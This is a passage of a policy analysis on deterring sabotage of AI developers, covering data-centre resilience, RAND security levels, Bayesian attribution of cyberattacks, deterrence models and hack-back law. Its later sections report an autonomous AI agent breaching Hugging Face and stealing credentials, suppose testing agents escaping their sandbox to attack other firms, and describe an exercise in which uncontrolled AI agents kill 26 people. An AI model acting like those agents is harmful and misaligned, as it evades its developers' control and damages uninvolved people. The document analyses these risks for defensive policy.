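If an attacker disables a whole data centre, the company can't use a copy of the weights until it finds somewhere to run it. The American Security Project describes a fully fault-tolerant design as one that duplicates the entire system, including the power, cooling and AI chips. To protect against the most extreme threats, the duplicate should be at another site, possibly hundreds of miles away. Iran's drone attack of March 2026 damaged three Amazon sites in two neighbouring countries and caused outages across the region, which is a good argument for distance. A second site doesn't protect against corrupted data or software, though, because the company would probably copy those to it as well.

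Duplication on this scale is extremely expensive. The Stargate data centre planned for the United Arab Emirates, which Iran threatened but did not strike, is a $30 billion project according to Help Net Security, and a full duplicate would presumably cost about the same. Companies could share spare sites to reduce the expense. One spare for every five sites of the same size would add only 20% to the cost, and would be enough unless the attacker disabled two at once.

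Data centres have hardly any spare capacity at the moment. The American Security Project says that 1% of American data centre space is still available, and estimates that about 60% of the capacity planned for 2027 was stalled in May 2026. A company that lost a site could free some chips elsewhere by dropping less urgent work. This would help it keep serving customers, because it can spread their requests over many locations. But a large training run needs many chips working closely together, so to resume one, the company might have to divert most of another large site from serving customers.

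On-site batteries, generators and water tanks protect a data centre against short interruptions, and a stock of critical spare parts would shorten the long repairs that Gladstone AI warned about. During longer outages, the data centre depends on its local utilities. The OpenAI and Oracle site in Abilene, Texas, draws about 295 megawatts, so replacing its grid supply for months would mean building a power station.

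State hackers have already broken into utilities. The American Security Project reports that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, spent ten months inside a small Massachusetts utility that distributes electricity and treats drinking water. The FBI identified about 200 organisations compromised in the same campaign. In November 2023, Iranian hackers attacked a water authority in Pennsylvania and forced it to switch to manual operation. Being able to run equipment by hand makes a utility more resilient, but many utilities that supply data centres have very few IT staff to deal with an attack.

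An AI company can't fix this alone, because it doesn't control the utilities. No single federal agency oversees the combined risk to water, power and data centres. The American Security Project wants the government to designate AI data centres as a seventeenth critical infrastructure sector, with minimum security standards and a lead agency. This would make one agency responsible for the problem, but it wouldn't create spare capacity.

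### RAND's security levels

The best-known scale of defences for AI companies comes from RAND's 2024 study, which drew on interviews with 32 experts. Each level describes the attacker a system should usually be able to stop, and includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of its measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic security |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights kept only on servers, in guarded data centres |
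| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Restricted access to weights, checks against a trusted baseline, two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations, of which they can run more than 100 a year | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| 5 | The most capable states in their few top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, no key recovery, eight independent layers |

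RAND judged in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts mostly agreed about the lower levels but not about the top levels. Some thought the measures for level 3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation.

The levels are mainly a guide to preventing theft, because RAND restricted the study to the theft, copying or mimicry of weights and excluded the model's integrity and availability. Many of the measures still hinder sabotage, since thieves and saboteurs often need the same access. Limits on outgoing data are a serious obstacle to a thief, who has to extract terabytes, but they may not stop a saboteur who only needs to introduce a small change. A saboteur may also leave the weights alone if the training data or the cooling system is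 easier to reach.

Some security measures could make sabotage more damaging. At level 5, staff must put security well ahead of availability, which can mean refusing to connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a critical fault. This is sensible if the main danger is theft, but it could prolong an outage that a saboteur has caused. A company's security level is therefore a poor guide to how quickly it could recover. Measuring recovery time would require a different test, such as disabling part of a system in an exercise and timing the repair.

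There is little public evidence of how far developers have got. The speaker in *Security* says companies' positions on the scale are not publicly stated anywhere. The Financial Times report that put OpenAI and Anthropic at about level 3 remains unverified. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adapts the scale to research secrets instead of weights. They think most frontier developers might already be taking the measures for the two lowest levels, and could probably start on the third now. Levels 4 and 5 would require major changes in how the companies work and perhaps government support. They were judging what is practical and did not audit any company.

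If the reported level is right, the leading developers are not prepared for even the routine operations of a capable state. Successful sabotage takes more than gaining access, but Belmark would have good reason to estimate that s is fairly high.

Secrecy about defences also weakens deterrence, because s is the attacker's own estimate. If Tarn quietly improves its security, it may defeat Belmark's operation without discouraging it. Publishing the details would help attackers, but an independent auditor could confirm that Tarn had reached a certain standard without saying how. The American think tank IFP wants government bodies to agree on security guidelines for model weights and to build a prototype in a government facility. This proposal might eventually provide such a standard, although it is also about theft.

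### The AGI Rideout strategy

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) extends the idea of resilience to a whole country. In *AGI Rideout* (2026), a RAND podcast about the strategy, Mueller describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is at least as good as humans at a fairly wide range of functions and can do much of the work of improving itself. Many people in Washington expect that the first country to build AGI will gain a decisive and lasting advantage. Frelinger and Mueller think an all-out race based on this belief is dangerous, whether or not the belief is true.

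Under Frelinger and Mueller's strategy, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' military uses of advanced AI. It would not try to slow AI progress or aim to win the race. Frelinger and Mueller take inspiration from the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. The best known was the building of forces that could survive a surprise attack, which left each side with less to gain from striking first.

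In the inequality, a resilient industry lowers s and B for anyone considering sabotage of American AI. The military countermeasures lower America's own L, because a country that expects to cope with a rival's AGI has less reason to sabotage it. Neither does much to reduce China's fear of American AI. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* adds mutual restraint and assurance to resilience. These address that fear more directly but require the two governments to cooperate.

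The cost of this strategy is uncertain. *ANALYTICAL EVALUATION REPORT* (2026), a review on a personal blog, reports that Frelinger and Mueller call it "relatively low-cost". The reviewer objects that hardening and dispersing the industry would be expensive and could slow innovation, but gives no figures. The American Security Project calls for at least 500 billion dollars of investment in computing beyond current projections by 2030, and 2 billion dollars for cyber and physical defences. These figures are rough at best, because its references for them are a consultancy's forecast of demand for computing and a property adviser's guide to data centre prices. Still, guards and security software plausibly cost far less than spare capacity. New data centres may not provide that capacity, because demand for computing already exceeds supply and companies will want to use every chip.

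A company also has too little reason to pay for all the protection its country might want. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year of sabotage that costs Tarn 200 million dollars and Arvania as a whole 2 billion. Preventing it is worth 10 million dollars a year to Tarn but 100 million to Arvania. The difference is an argument for public money, and Gekker and colleagues recommend public investment in security that companies can't justify commercially. Some of them work for firms that sell AI security services, a conflict of interest they disclose, so an independent estimate of the costs would be useful. If the government paid for spare capacity, it would also need a contract that kept the chips free or let it reclaim them in an emergency.

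A huge fixed site is unlikely ever to be resilient on its own. Good backups and a store of parts could make most cyberattacks on it a temporary nuisance, but the building can't be hidden or moved, and a rival that can't get in through the network may turn to missiles. Rideout would protect American AI as a whole better than it would protect the leading company, because a country can spread the risk over many sites and several developers, while a project that depends on one enormous site can't. This weakness is important because a rival that only wants to delay the leading project by six months may need to disable just one building.

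## Finding out who did it

Some attacks will get past the defences, and Arvania can punish Belmark for one only if it is confident that Belmark was responsible. Attribution means judging who carried out an attack and who is responsible for it. The deterrence formula represented this with d, the chance that the victim recognises the damage as an attack, and a, the chance that it then identifies the attacker. A real investigation has more steps, and Tarn and Arvania could get stuck at any of them.

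### From a fault to an accusation

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes attribution as a process of reducing uncertainty, though people often treat it as a technical puzzle that investigators either solve or don't. Technical staff work out how the attackers got in, other analysts work out what kind of operation it was, and senior officials judge who was behind it and why. The work can also run in the other direction, since technical staff may use a political suspicion to decide where to look. The table adapts this account to the sabotage of an AI project.

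| Step | What investigators must establish | Typical evidence | A common mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Someone caused the fault on purpose | Altered files, results that nobody can reproduce | Engineers blame their own code |
| Machines and tools | How the attackers got in and what they used | Access logs, server addresses, malicious code | The trail ends at somebody else's computer |
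| People | Who operated the tools | Online names, working hours, language | The attackers planted the clues |
| State responsibility | Whether a government was behind those people | Intercepted messages, informants | Investigators see what they expected to see |
| Publication | What to tell allies and the public | All of the above, minus what must stay secret | The public case is too thin to convince anyone |

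Attackers leave traces because they reuse servers and code, since building everything afresh for each operation is expensive. Rid and Buchanan report that researchers were reasonably certain the makers of Stuxnet also wrote a program called Duqu, because the two shared important code that few others could have had. Servers are a less reliable clue, since attackers can rent or hijack them anywhere. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2019), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, recount how the US Department of Defense traced a series of intrusions to Abu Dhabi in 1998. The United States was preparing for possible military action in Iraq, and investigators at first blamed the Iraqis. A strike team went to Abu Dhabi and found only a room full of servers. The real attackers, two sixteen-year-olds in San Francisco and an eighteen-year-old Israeli, had routed their traffic through them.

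Identifying a hacker can help link an attack to an organisation. In 2014 Nathaniel Hartley, a researcher at the security firm CrowdStrike, was investigating an intruder who used the name "cpyy". Registration records connected the name to a man called Chen Ping, and an online photo album had a folder labelled "office". Details in the pictures led Hartley to a building in Shanghai, the headquarters of a Chinese army unit. Working hours can also help. The Chinese officers whom the United States indicted that year had set their servers to be inactive overnight, at weekends and during lunch, on Shanghai time. But Rid and Buchanan warn that attackers can easily fake both working hours and language clues.

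Establishing that a government was behind those people usually takes evidence from outside the victim's network. In the late 1990s the FBI struggled with a huge set of intrusions into American military and research networks, known as Moonlight Maze. The Defense Department then joined the investigation, and its analysts combined the digital evidence with intercepted signals and human sources. They even checked old overhead images of suspect buildings for new communications equipment. They eventually attributed the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable confidence. Rid and Buchanan think a state with capable intelligence agencies can do this better than even a very good private firm. Tarn could probably handle the first two steps alone, but it would need Arvania's help with the fourth, and might have to hand over logs that contain its trade secrets.

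Uncertainty tends to increase from one step to the next, and investigators can rely on prejudice where they lack evidence. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators who discover that a few Saudi Shia activists hacked the national oil company, and who might then assume that Iran had given the orders, even if the evidence didn't fully support it. If the tampering at Tarn turned out to be the work of an employee with relatives in Belmark, Arvania could easily make the same mistake.

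Knowing who carried out an attack may not be enough to justify punishment. In *Extending the 'Attribution Problem'*, Sakellariadis argues that it is also not enough for deterrence, and that the further analysis needed takes time and discourages states from relying on punishment. Arvania would also want to know what Belmark was trying to do and how closely its government was involved, which is partly a legal question.

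The last step is deciding what to publish. A public accusation does the most damage to the attacker's reputation (N in the longer version of the formula). It may also lead the attackers to abandon the operation or change their methods. But proving the case in public could expose an informant or show the attackers which mistakes gave them away. *The Law & Politics of Cyberattack Attribution* argues for applying legal standards to public accusations against states, even though politics may largely decide whether governments make them. The evidence is often good enough to support an accusation. Egloff writes in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that, contrary to conventional wisdom, states have become better at attribution and investigators have traced much of the significant activity.

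### Recognising sabotage in a training run

Tarn's engineers spent ten weeks on the first step. The delay is partly excusable, because training runs often go wrong for innocent reasons and engineers who investigated every fault as possible sabotage would never finish one. If each chip failed only once in five years, a run on 50,000 chips would still have about 27 failures a day. Software bugs, bad data and chips that give wrong answers without any warning would add to that.

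When sabotage is rare, even an accurate automatic alarm can flag mostly innocent faults. Suppose that 1 in 500 of Tarn's unexplained faults is sabotage, and that its monitoring flags 90% of the sabotage but also 2% of the innocent faults. Out of 1,000 faults, it would flag roughly 2 cases of sabotage and 20 innocent faults, so a flagged fault would have only about an 8% chance of being sabotage. If a second, equally accurate check also flagged the fault, the chance would rise to about 80%, but only if the two checks made their mistakes for unrelated reasons.

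Routine repairs can also destroy evidence. An engineer who thinks a machine is broken may wipe or replace it, then restart the training run from a snapshot. This gets the run going again quickly, but may leave investigators with nothing to examine if someone later suspects sabotage.

Iran had a similar problem with Stuxnet. Baliga and colleagues write that for more than a year, the Iranians blamed their failing centrifuges on faulty parts, incompetent engineering or sabotage by their own people. European security researchers eventually uncovered the worm, which was infecting computers all over the world. Tarn couldn't count on outside researchers, who would have nothing to find if the tampering never left Tarn's own training cluster. Gekker and colleagues want to make it easier for companies to share incident reports, which might partly make up for this. A strange slowdown that looks like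 a bug at one company would be hard to explain innocently if it appeared at three companies that use different software.

Victims can also mistake an accident or a test for an attack. In 2008 the Department of Defense found that a worm on its computers had gained access to an enormous quantity of war plans. The leading theory was that a foreign intelligence agency, probably Russian, had used a USB drive to get it in, and the department banned USB drives for years. Others think the worm was fairly crude and may have arrived by accident. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI about an apparent Russian attempt to break into its voter database. It turned out to be a test by hackers hired by the party's Michigan branch. AI companies also pay people to test their systems by attacking them, so Tarn would need to rule out a test before it called the government.

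### Whether severe attacks are easier to trace

Severe attacks would bring the harshest response if traced, and Lindsay (2015) argues in *Tipping the Scales* that they are also easier to attribute than minor ones. Victims spend far more on finding the culprit after a severe attack, and an ambitious operation gives the attacker more chances to make a mistake. If so, the thousands of minor intrusions that nobody traces are weak evidence of whether an attacker could get away with a severe one. Rid and Buchanan likewise observe that there are too few investigators for the number of incidents, so how hard anyone looks for the culprit often depends on the damage.

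The argument is convincing for an attack that takes a data centre offline. Everyone would notice, Arvania would assign its best investigators, and only a limited number of groups could have done it.

Slow corruption of a model's weights is a harder test of Lindsay's argument, because a victim's effort depends on the damage it knows about. While Tarn's engineers blame their own code, they spend nothing on finding an attacker. Once they discover the tampering, the argument begins to apply, but by then the evidence is old. If Tarn deletes its access logs after 90 days, it has lost the record of how Belmark's operatives first got into the network the previous spring. Keeping the logs for a year or two would preserve that record and cost little.

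To pass for a bug, the tampering has to fit Tarn's own training software, which few outsiders know in detail, so the suspects would mostly be insiders and people who had already stolen the code. Tarn would learn less from the attacker's motive. A state that uses sabotage to extract a concession has to reveal what it wants, which strongly hints at its identity. Belmark only wants the model to be late, so it doesn't need to demand anything, and every other rival of Tarn's would benefit from the delay too.

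Lindsay could therefore be right about the chance of tracing sabotage once it is noticed (a), and Belmark could still be fairly safe, because the chance of noticing it (d) is so low. Suppose Belmark thinks Tarn has a 20% chance of recognising the corruption, and that Arvania would then have a 90% chance of tracing it. The chance of both is 18%, compared with 42% in the original example, where d was 0.7 and a was only 0.6. For this kind of sabotage, Arvania would gain more from helping companies to notice tampering than from hiring more experts to trace it.

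### How sure is sure enough

Suppose Tarn has found the tampering, and Arvania's analysts think there are three possible explanations. Before looking at the detailed evidence, they assign a probability of 0.6 to an attack by Belmark, 0.2 to an attack by Dorland, a smaller rival, and 0.2 to no state attack. The third possibility includes a resentful employee or an innocent fault.

The investigators then find code that resembles Belmark's earlier work, on a server that Belmark has used before. They estimate that they would find this evidence with probability 0.5 if Belmark were guilty, 0.2 if Dorland were, and 0.05 if no state were involved. To update their beliefs, they multiply each starting probability by the corresponding estimate, then divide each product by the sum of the products, 0.35.

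| Explanation | Starting probability | Chance of the evidence | Product | Updated probability | If Dorland can imitate Belmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belmark | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Dorland | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| No state attack | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Whether 0.86 is enough depends on what a mistake would cost. Say that punishing the guilty state is worth 10 to Arvania and punishing an innocent one costs it 40, compared with doing nothing. If p is the probability that Belmark did it, retaliating is worthwhile when:

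**10 × p > 40 × (1 − p)**

This holds when p is above 0.8, so Arvania retaliates.

The last column assumes that Dorland can imitate Belmark perfectly, which raises the chance of finding this evidence after a Dorland attack from 0.2 to 0.5. The total becomes 0.41, and the probability that Belmark is guilty falls to 0.73. Retaliation would now leave Arvania worse off by about 3.4 on average, whereas before it would have gained about 2.9. Belmark is still three times as likely as Dorland to be guilty, but the possibility of a false flag has reversed the decision. Dorland's ability to imitate Belmark therefore protects Belmark even if Dorland didn't attack.

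Arvania may be unsure how well Dorland can imitate Belmark. Its decision changes once it puts the chance that Dorland would have produced a perfect imitation above about 42%. The decision can change back if Arvania finds a clue that Dorland couldn't have planted, such as an intercepted conversation between Belmark's officials. If that clue is twice as likely if Belmark is guilty as under either of the other explanations, the probability that Belmark did it rises from 0.73 to 0.85.

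The starting probabilities also matter. If the analysts had started with a probability of 0.4 for each of Belmark and Dorland, the same evidence with no imitation would have raised the probability that Belmark was responsible to only 0.69. An accusation that appears to rest on code and servers may depend heavily on whom the analysts already distrusted.

Real attackers plant false clues. American officials believe that Russian military intelligence attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea and used North Korean internet addresses to shift the blame. *Toward Practical Cyber Counter Deception* (Porter, 2016) explains why the usual ways of spotting deception work badly online. Someone who fakes an army camp has limited resources and usually gets some detail wrong, but the resources for faking evidence online are effectively limitless. The forger may also gain from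 the retaliation itself. Dorland might welcome a fight between Arvania and Belmark, and a game-theoretic model by Edwards (2017) includes this kind of mischievous third party among the things that can undermine a peace.

### When there are several suspects

So far the starting probabilities have been fixed. But Belmark and Dorland can both guess whom Arvania will suspect, and this affects how willing they are to attack. Baliga and colleagues built a model of this situation and published the final version in 2020.

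In the model, at most one potential attacker at a time gets an opportunity to attack and decides whether to take it. The defender then receives a signal, which stands for all the evidence it has. The signal may lead the defender to miss a real attack, perceive one that never happened, or blame the wrong attacker. The defender then decides whether to retaliate, and against whom. Each attacker compares its benefit from attacking with the extra risk of punishment that attacking brings.

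The defender gains y from punishing a guilty attacker and y − 1 from punishing an innocent one. If β is the probability that a suspect is guilty, the defender retaliates when y is greater than 1 − β. The same rule applies in the example, where Arvania gained 10 from punishing the right state, which was 50 more than it got from punishing the wrong one. If 50 counts as one unit, y is 10/50, or 0.2, so Arvania retaliates when β is above 0.8.

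When one suspect becomes more aggressive, the others become more likely to attack too. Suppose Belmark and Dorland attack equally often and leave identical evidence, so that each is 50% likely to be behind any given attack. If Belmark then starts attacking three times as often, the next time Arvania finds such evidence it will think Belmark is 75% likely to be responsible and Dorland 25%. Dorland can now expect less retaliation if it attacks, so it will attack more.

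Baliga and colleagues prove that the model has only one equilibrium, so the attacks don't escalate endlessly. Suspicion depends on how often each attacker strikes compared with the others. If both states doubled their attacks, neither would look less suspicious than before, so neither would gain further protection.

A defender that concentrates on its worst enemy can therefore encourage everyone else to attack. Baliga and colleagues criticise the Pentagon's 2018 cyber strategy for focusing on China and Russia in this way. They would direct extra retaliation at the attackers that are easiest to deter, meaning those whose attacks are easy to trace and who respond most to the risk of punishment. Their model also predicts that attackers will prefer to impersonate states that are aggressive and easy to identify. If someone sabotaged an American AI company today, many people would suspect China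 first, which makes China an attractive state to impersonate.

Better detection usually strengthens deterrence in the model, but it can weaken it by making evidence of who attacked less reliable. Suppose that 80% of Belmark's attacks leave Belmark-like evidence, and that Tarn never notices Dorland's attacks. When Arvania sees Belmark-like evidence, it knows that Belmark is guilty and retaliates. Tarn then installs better monitoring, which catches Dorland's attacks too, but half of them also leave Belmark-like evidence. If the two states attack equally often, the chance that Belmark was behind an attack with Belmark-like evidence is now 62%. Arvania needs to be 80% sure before it retaliates, so Belmark escapes a punishment it would have suffered under the old monitoring.

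Tarn should still install the monitoring, because it can help stop an attack sooner, so that less work is lost. But Arvania shouldn't assume that detecting more attacks will improve deterrence. Baliga and colleagues find that better detection reliably improves deterrence if it doesn't affect how easy the attackers are to identify. Reducing false alarms also helps.

Demanding too much certainty can weaken deterrence as well. Suppose Arvania always retaliates when it finds a kind of evidence that makes Belmark 86% likely to be guilty. A new forensic test then splits these cases into two equal groups, one with a 96% chance of guilt and one with 76%. Arvania now retaliates only in the first group, so a guilty Belmark escapes in about 44% of the cases where it would previously have been punished. But Arvania also punishes an innocent Belmark in 2% of all these cases instead of 14%, and a government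 might reasonably accept weaker deterrence in return for fewer wrongful punishments.

Arvania could deter more attacks by committing in advance to a policy on retaliation, but that policy shouldn't always be harsher. When the evidence is ambiguous, Baliga and colleagues find, the best policy may be to retaliate less after some signals, because attackers who know they face punishment attack less often, and a larger share of the remaining alarms are then mistakes. According to The National Interest's *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, some people want to hold governments responsible for any cyberattack from their territory, whoever carried it out. This would make sense if cyberattacks could be attributed as reliably as nuclear strikes.

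The model is theoretical, supported by examples of past cyberattacks but not by statistical tests. It assumes that a defender would always be willing to punish an attacker it had identified with certainty. That may not be true of a government when the damage falls on private companies, and a government reluctant to retaliate for reasons other than doubt about who attacked would deter less than the model predicts.

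### How officials respond when they don't know

Two sets of crisis exercises suggest how officials might handle this uncertainty. *Infinite Potential* (2025), by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, held at RAND and lasting about two hours each. Participants played senior US officials responding to a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. They first discussed their options without being told who was responsible. The scenario then moved forward a week, and they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack.

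In the first part, the participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt any Chinese move elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was spreading through the world's networks, they needed China's help quickly. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking it to cooperate, so acting on a wrong guess would have ruled out the right response.

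Participants therefore also looked for "no-regret" measures, which would be sensible whoever was guilty. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. But isolating a data centre carries a risk for an AI company, because it could interrupt a training run as effectively as sabotage would. An attacker might only need to convince the company that the data centre had been compromised.

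Participants in all four runs suggested investing in faster attribution, but the exercises can't show how often officials would respond in a particular way. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. Smith and colleagues mainly wanted to identify what a government should prepare, and drew their findings from notes on the discussions.

*A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* (Harding, 2025) describes three games at CSIS, a Washington think tank, with attribution of varying quality. In the Russian scenario, a cyberattack cut off heating for millions of Americans in winter and indirectly caused a few deaths. One security firm confidently blamed the Russian government, another blamed activists, and American intelligence agencies had not reached a view. In the Chinese scenario, an attack on a Chicago water plant poisoned thousands of people,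 and the agencies blamed China with low confidence. In the Iranian scenario, an attack destroyed the Hoover Dam and killed thousands, and the agencies blamed Iran with high confidence.

Greater uncertainty about whether a government was responsible led to slower and more tentative responses. Some participants in the Russian game wanted to accuse Moscow before the evidence was complete, because they feared that waiting would look weak. Others thought they could do little that day, and asked how they would justify force to their allies. One complained that "we are not sure who to impose costs against". In the Iranian game, by contrast, participants immediately wanted a forceful response.

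The Iranian attack also killed far more people, and Iran is a weaker opponent than Russia or China. Harding acknowledges that more games would be needed to separate these causes, so the comparison can't show how much difference attribution made. The Chinese game is more informative. The evidence was also weak there, but participants argued about it less, apparently because China was moving against Taiwan at the same time. They used the political situation to make up for missing evidence, much as Arvania's analysts did when they gave Belmark a starting probability of 0.6. This is reasonable if the situation does make one culprit more likely, but a state planning a false-flag attack would exploit it.

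### The Hugging Face breach

A breach in July 2026 shows how AI agents could make attribution harder. Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that an intruder had accessed some internal datasets and several credentials for its services. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the whole intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system. The company had found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. The breach was therefore closer to theft than to sabotage, but it raised the same attribution problem.

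Hugging Face completed the first step within days and made good progress on the second. It initially tried to use leading AI models for the analysis, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), but their safety restrictions blocked work on malicious software. It then used GLM, a Chinese family of models. An AI company that expects to investigate an attack with AI should check beforehand that the model's safety restrictions allow this work.

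The company knew what kind of system had attacked it but didn't name a culprit in its announcement. A government, a criminal or a curious teenager can use a capable AI agent. The agent has no regular working hours or personal photos, so investigators may lack several of the clues they have used to identify people.

The attack may also have happened without anyone ordering it. Suppose an American developer is testing how well its AI agents can hack, and the agents escape from the test and break into another company. Analysts who began by asking which country would benefit would be misled. The developer's logs could show where the attack came from, but the victim doesn't have them.

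If the United States assumed that China was responsible and disabled a Chinese data centre in retaliation, it would be attacking an uninvolved country over something an American company's software had done. China would have good reason to treat this as unprovoked aggression. The retaliation also wouldn't stop the agents. A theft of credentials like the one at Hugging Face would hardly justify such a response. But if an equally mysterious attack shut down several data centres, officials would be under much more pressure to act before they knew who was responsible.

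This possibility also affects Arvania's calculation. Its analysts gave the evidence only a 0.05 chance of appearing if no state was involved. An AI agent that had learned from published examples of Belmark's code, and had hijacked the same server, might raise this to 0.3. The probability that Belmark did it would then be 0.30 out of 0.40, or 0.75, which is too low to justify retaliation even if Dorland can't imitate anyone. Before accusing Belmark, Arvania should ask the few companies that run such capable agents to check their logs, which might be the only way to find out that no state was involved.

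## What a sabotaged company and its government may lawfully do

Suppose Tarn has found the tampering and Arvania is fairly sure that Belmark was responsible. Tarn may secure its systems and claim compensation, but in most countries breaking into Belmark's computers would be a crime. Arvania may do more, but its harsher responses are lawful only if the damage was severe enough and Belmark's government was legally responsible for it.

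### What the company can do alone

Tarn should first preserve evidence by copying the corrupted snapshots and the access logs before anyone repairs anything, and recording who has handled them, because a court may later ask whether someone altered them. It can also publish some of what it finds, such as the attackers' code and server addresses, so that other companies can search their own systems for them. Naming a culprit is riskier, because a wrong accusation may lead to a libel suit, and even a correct one may push Arvania into responding before the intelligence services have finished their work.

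Tarn can close the accounts that the intruders used, replace its passwords and keys, and drop a supplier whose poor security let them in. The firms that rent servers to attackers or register their web domains can also help, because they are usually free to expel such customers. The US government has started to organise this kind of help against scammers. *US enlists private firms to cut scammers off from victims’ cash* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a new federal unit that passes intelligence to companies, which can then pause payments, take down malicious domains and ban accounts under their own terms of service. Government agencies handle the investigations, prosecutions and court-authorised seizures.

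A company can also go to court. Microsoft has a unit that disrupts attackers' infrastructure by legal means, according to CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*. American law lets victims of hacking sue for damages, but suing a foreign government is much harder because states are generally immune from each other's courts. For this reason, an American judge in 2019 dismissed the Democratic National Committee's claim against Russia over the hacking of the committee's computers. Tarn would have a better chance against an employee or contractor with assets in Arvania.

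Warning other developers may stop the same attack elsewhere, but companies worry about liability for what they share. Congress passed a law in 2015 to protect them, but has repeatedly let it lapse and then renewed it, according to *Trump Admin Cyber Strategy Centers Private Sector in Offensive Cyber Operations* (Cooper, Chertoff and Pillay, 2026). Deciding in advance who calls whom would also help. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked playbooks for responding to AI security incidents third for cost-effectiveness.

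A company that refers its case to the state may fear that investigators will go through its trade secrets. The FBI's first public cyber strategy, released in September 2026, promises to collect only evidence related to the crime and to use the least intrusive feasible method, according to Mondaq's *Declassified*. The FBI also says it can send specialists within hours of a significant incident, but this may be too late to catch intruders in the act. Some attackers have gone from targeting an organisation to gaining privileged access in under three hours, an FBI official says in MeriTalk's *FBI Launches 90-Day Countershift Cyber Defense Campaign*.

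### Why hacking back is usually a crime

Hack-back means breaking into the attacker's systems. Imagine Tarn is an American company and its engineers trace the tampering to a rented server abroad. They find a password in the attackers' code, log in, copy the records of who else has used the server, and wipe it. The engineers have probably broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, twice, first by taking information from a computer they had no permission to enter and then by deliberately damaging it. The Act covers almost any device connected to the internet and has no exception for people who were attacked first.

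The maximum penalties range from a year in prison for simple trespass to life if intentional damage causes a death, according to the Congressional Research Service. The server's owner, perhaps a hosting company that knew nothing about the attack, could also sue Tarn.

Even a threat to hack back can be illegal. The U.S. Code makes it a crime to threaten to damage a computer in order to extort money or anything else of value. Tarn would risk breaking this law if it threatened to damage the hackers' servers unless they paid for the lost training time. A private company is therefore badly placed to practise deterrence by punishment, because both the threat and the punishment may be crimes.

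Some techniques, such as beacons, are legally borderline. A beacon is code hidden in a file that reports the file's location if someone steals it. Tarn would plant it on its own network, but it would run on the thief's computer and send back data without permission. Cooper and colleagues think this might be illegal, though a company could argue that the thief consented by taking the file. Beacons are more useful against theft than against sabotage, since a saboteur who corrupts data in place may not take anything.

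The Act exempts authorised investigative, protective and intelligence work by government agencies. No court has decided whether this exemption covers a company working for the government, and Cooper and colleagues think it is unlikely to cover one acting alone. State laws and foreign laws, such as Britain's Computer Misuse Act, would also apply. A president can't cancel any of these laws by executive order, so an informal promise from officials in Washington wouldn't protect Tarn from a lawsuit in New York or a prosecution in Germany.

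### Whether to legalise it

Supporters of legalisation argue that companies have the skills and the government lacks the time. CSIS says some large companies have intelligence capabilities that effectively match a state's. The co-chair of a commission on America's cyber forces told Uren (2025), in *America Wants to Hack the Planet*, that the military's Cyber Command was already fully occupied with hostile states. That workload is a good reason to let companies pursue scammers, but a weaker one in Tarn's case, because dealing with hostile states is Cyber Command's job.

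Hack-back could also raise two of the estimates in Belmark's calculation. It could raise r because Tarn may be more willing than Arvania to retaliate, and a because looking inside the attackers' server may be the quickest way to identify them.

The main objection to companies striking back is that they will hit the wrong target. In the Abu Dhabi case of 1998, a company that retaliated hastily might have wiped somebody else's servers. A company could also ruin an intelligence operation by disabling a machine that its own government was secretly watching. If the attackers work for a state, they may come back with greater resources, and the company could be caught in a confrontation between two governments.

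An AI company would also gain less from hack-back than other victims might, because damaging the attacker's computers wouldn't reliably recover stolen weights or repair a corrupted model. Tarn would benefit most from permission to search the server for evidence without damaging anything. But if Belmark noticed the search, it couldn't easily tell whether Tarn was investigating the last attack or preparing its own.

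### American proposals

Representative Tom Graves introduced the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act in 2017 and again in 2019, but it made no progress. It would have given victims a defence against prosecution if they entered an attacker's computer to identify the attacker, disrupt a continuing intrusion or monitor the attacker's methods. They would first have had to notify the FBI and wait for it to acknowledge the notice. Uren points out that the bill would have let American companies act against any attacker, including the best state hackers, so Congress had no way to address worries about attribution and escalation.

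More recent bills would revive letters of marque, which were government licences for private ships to attack and capture foreign vessels. The United States last issued one in 1815. Representative David Schweikert's Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act of 2025 would let the president license private operators to seize people and property abroad, including a foreign government's property, if the president linked them to cybercrime and an act of aggression against the United States. Uren thought the bill had no chance of passing but expected its political message to be well received.

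Senator Mike Lee introduced a more detailed bill, the *Cyber Letters of Marque and Reprisal Act*, in the U.S. Senate in July 2026. The president would list targets in a public registry, and licence holders could attack them with malware. Licence holders would post a bond, keep records for at least five years and be immune from lawsuits over anything their licence expressly allowed. The government could take up to 15% of whatever they recovered to fund bounties.

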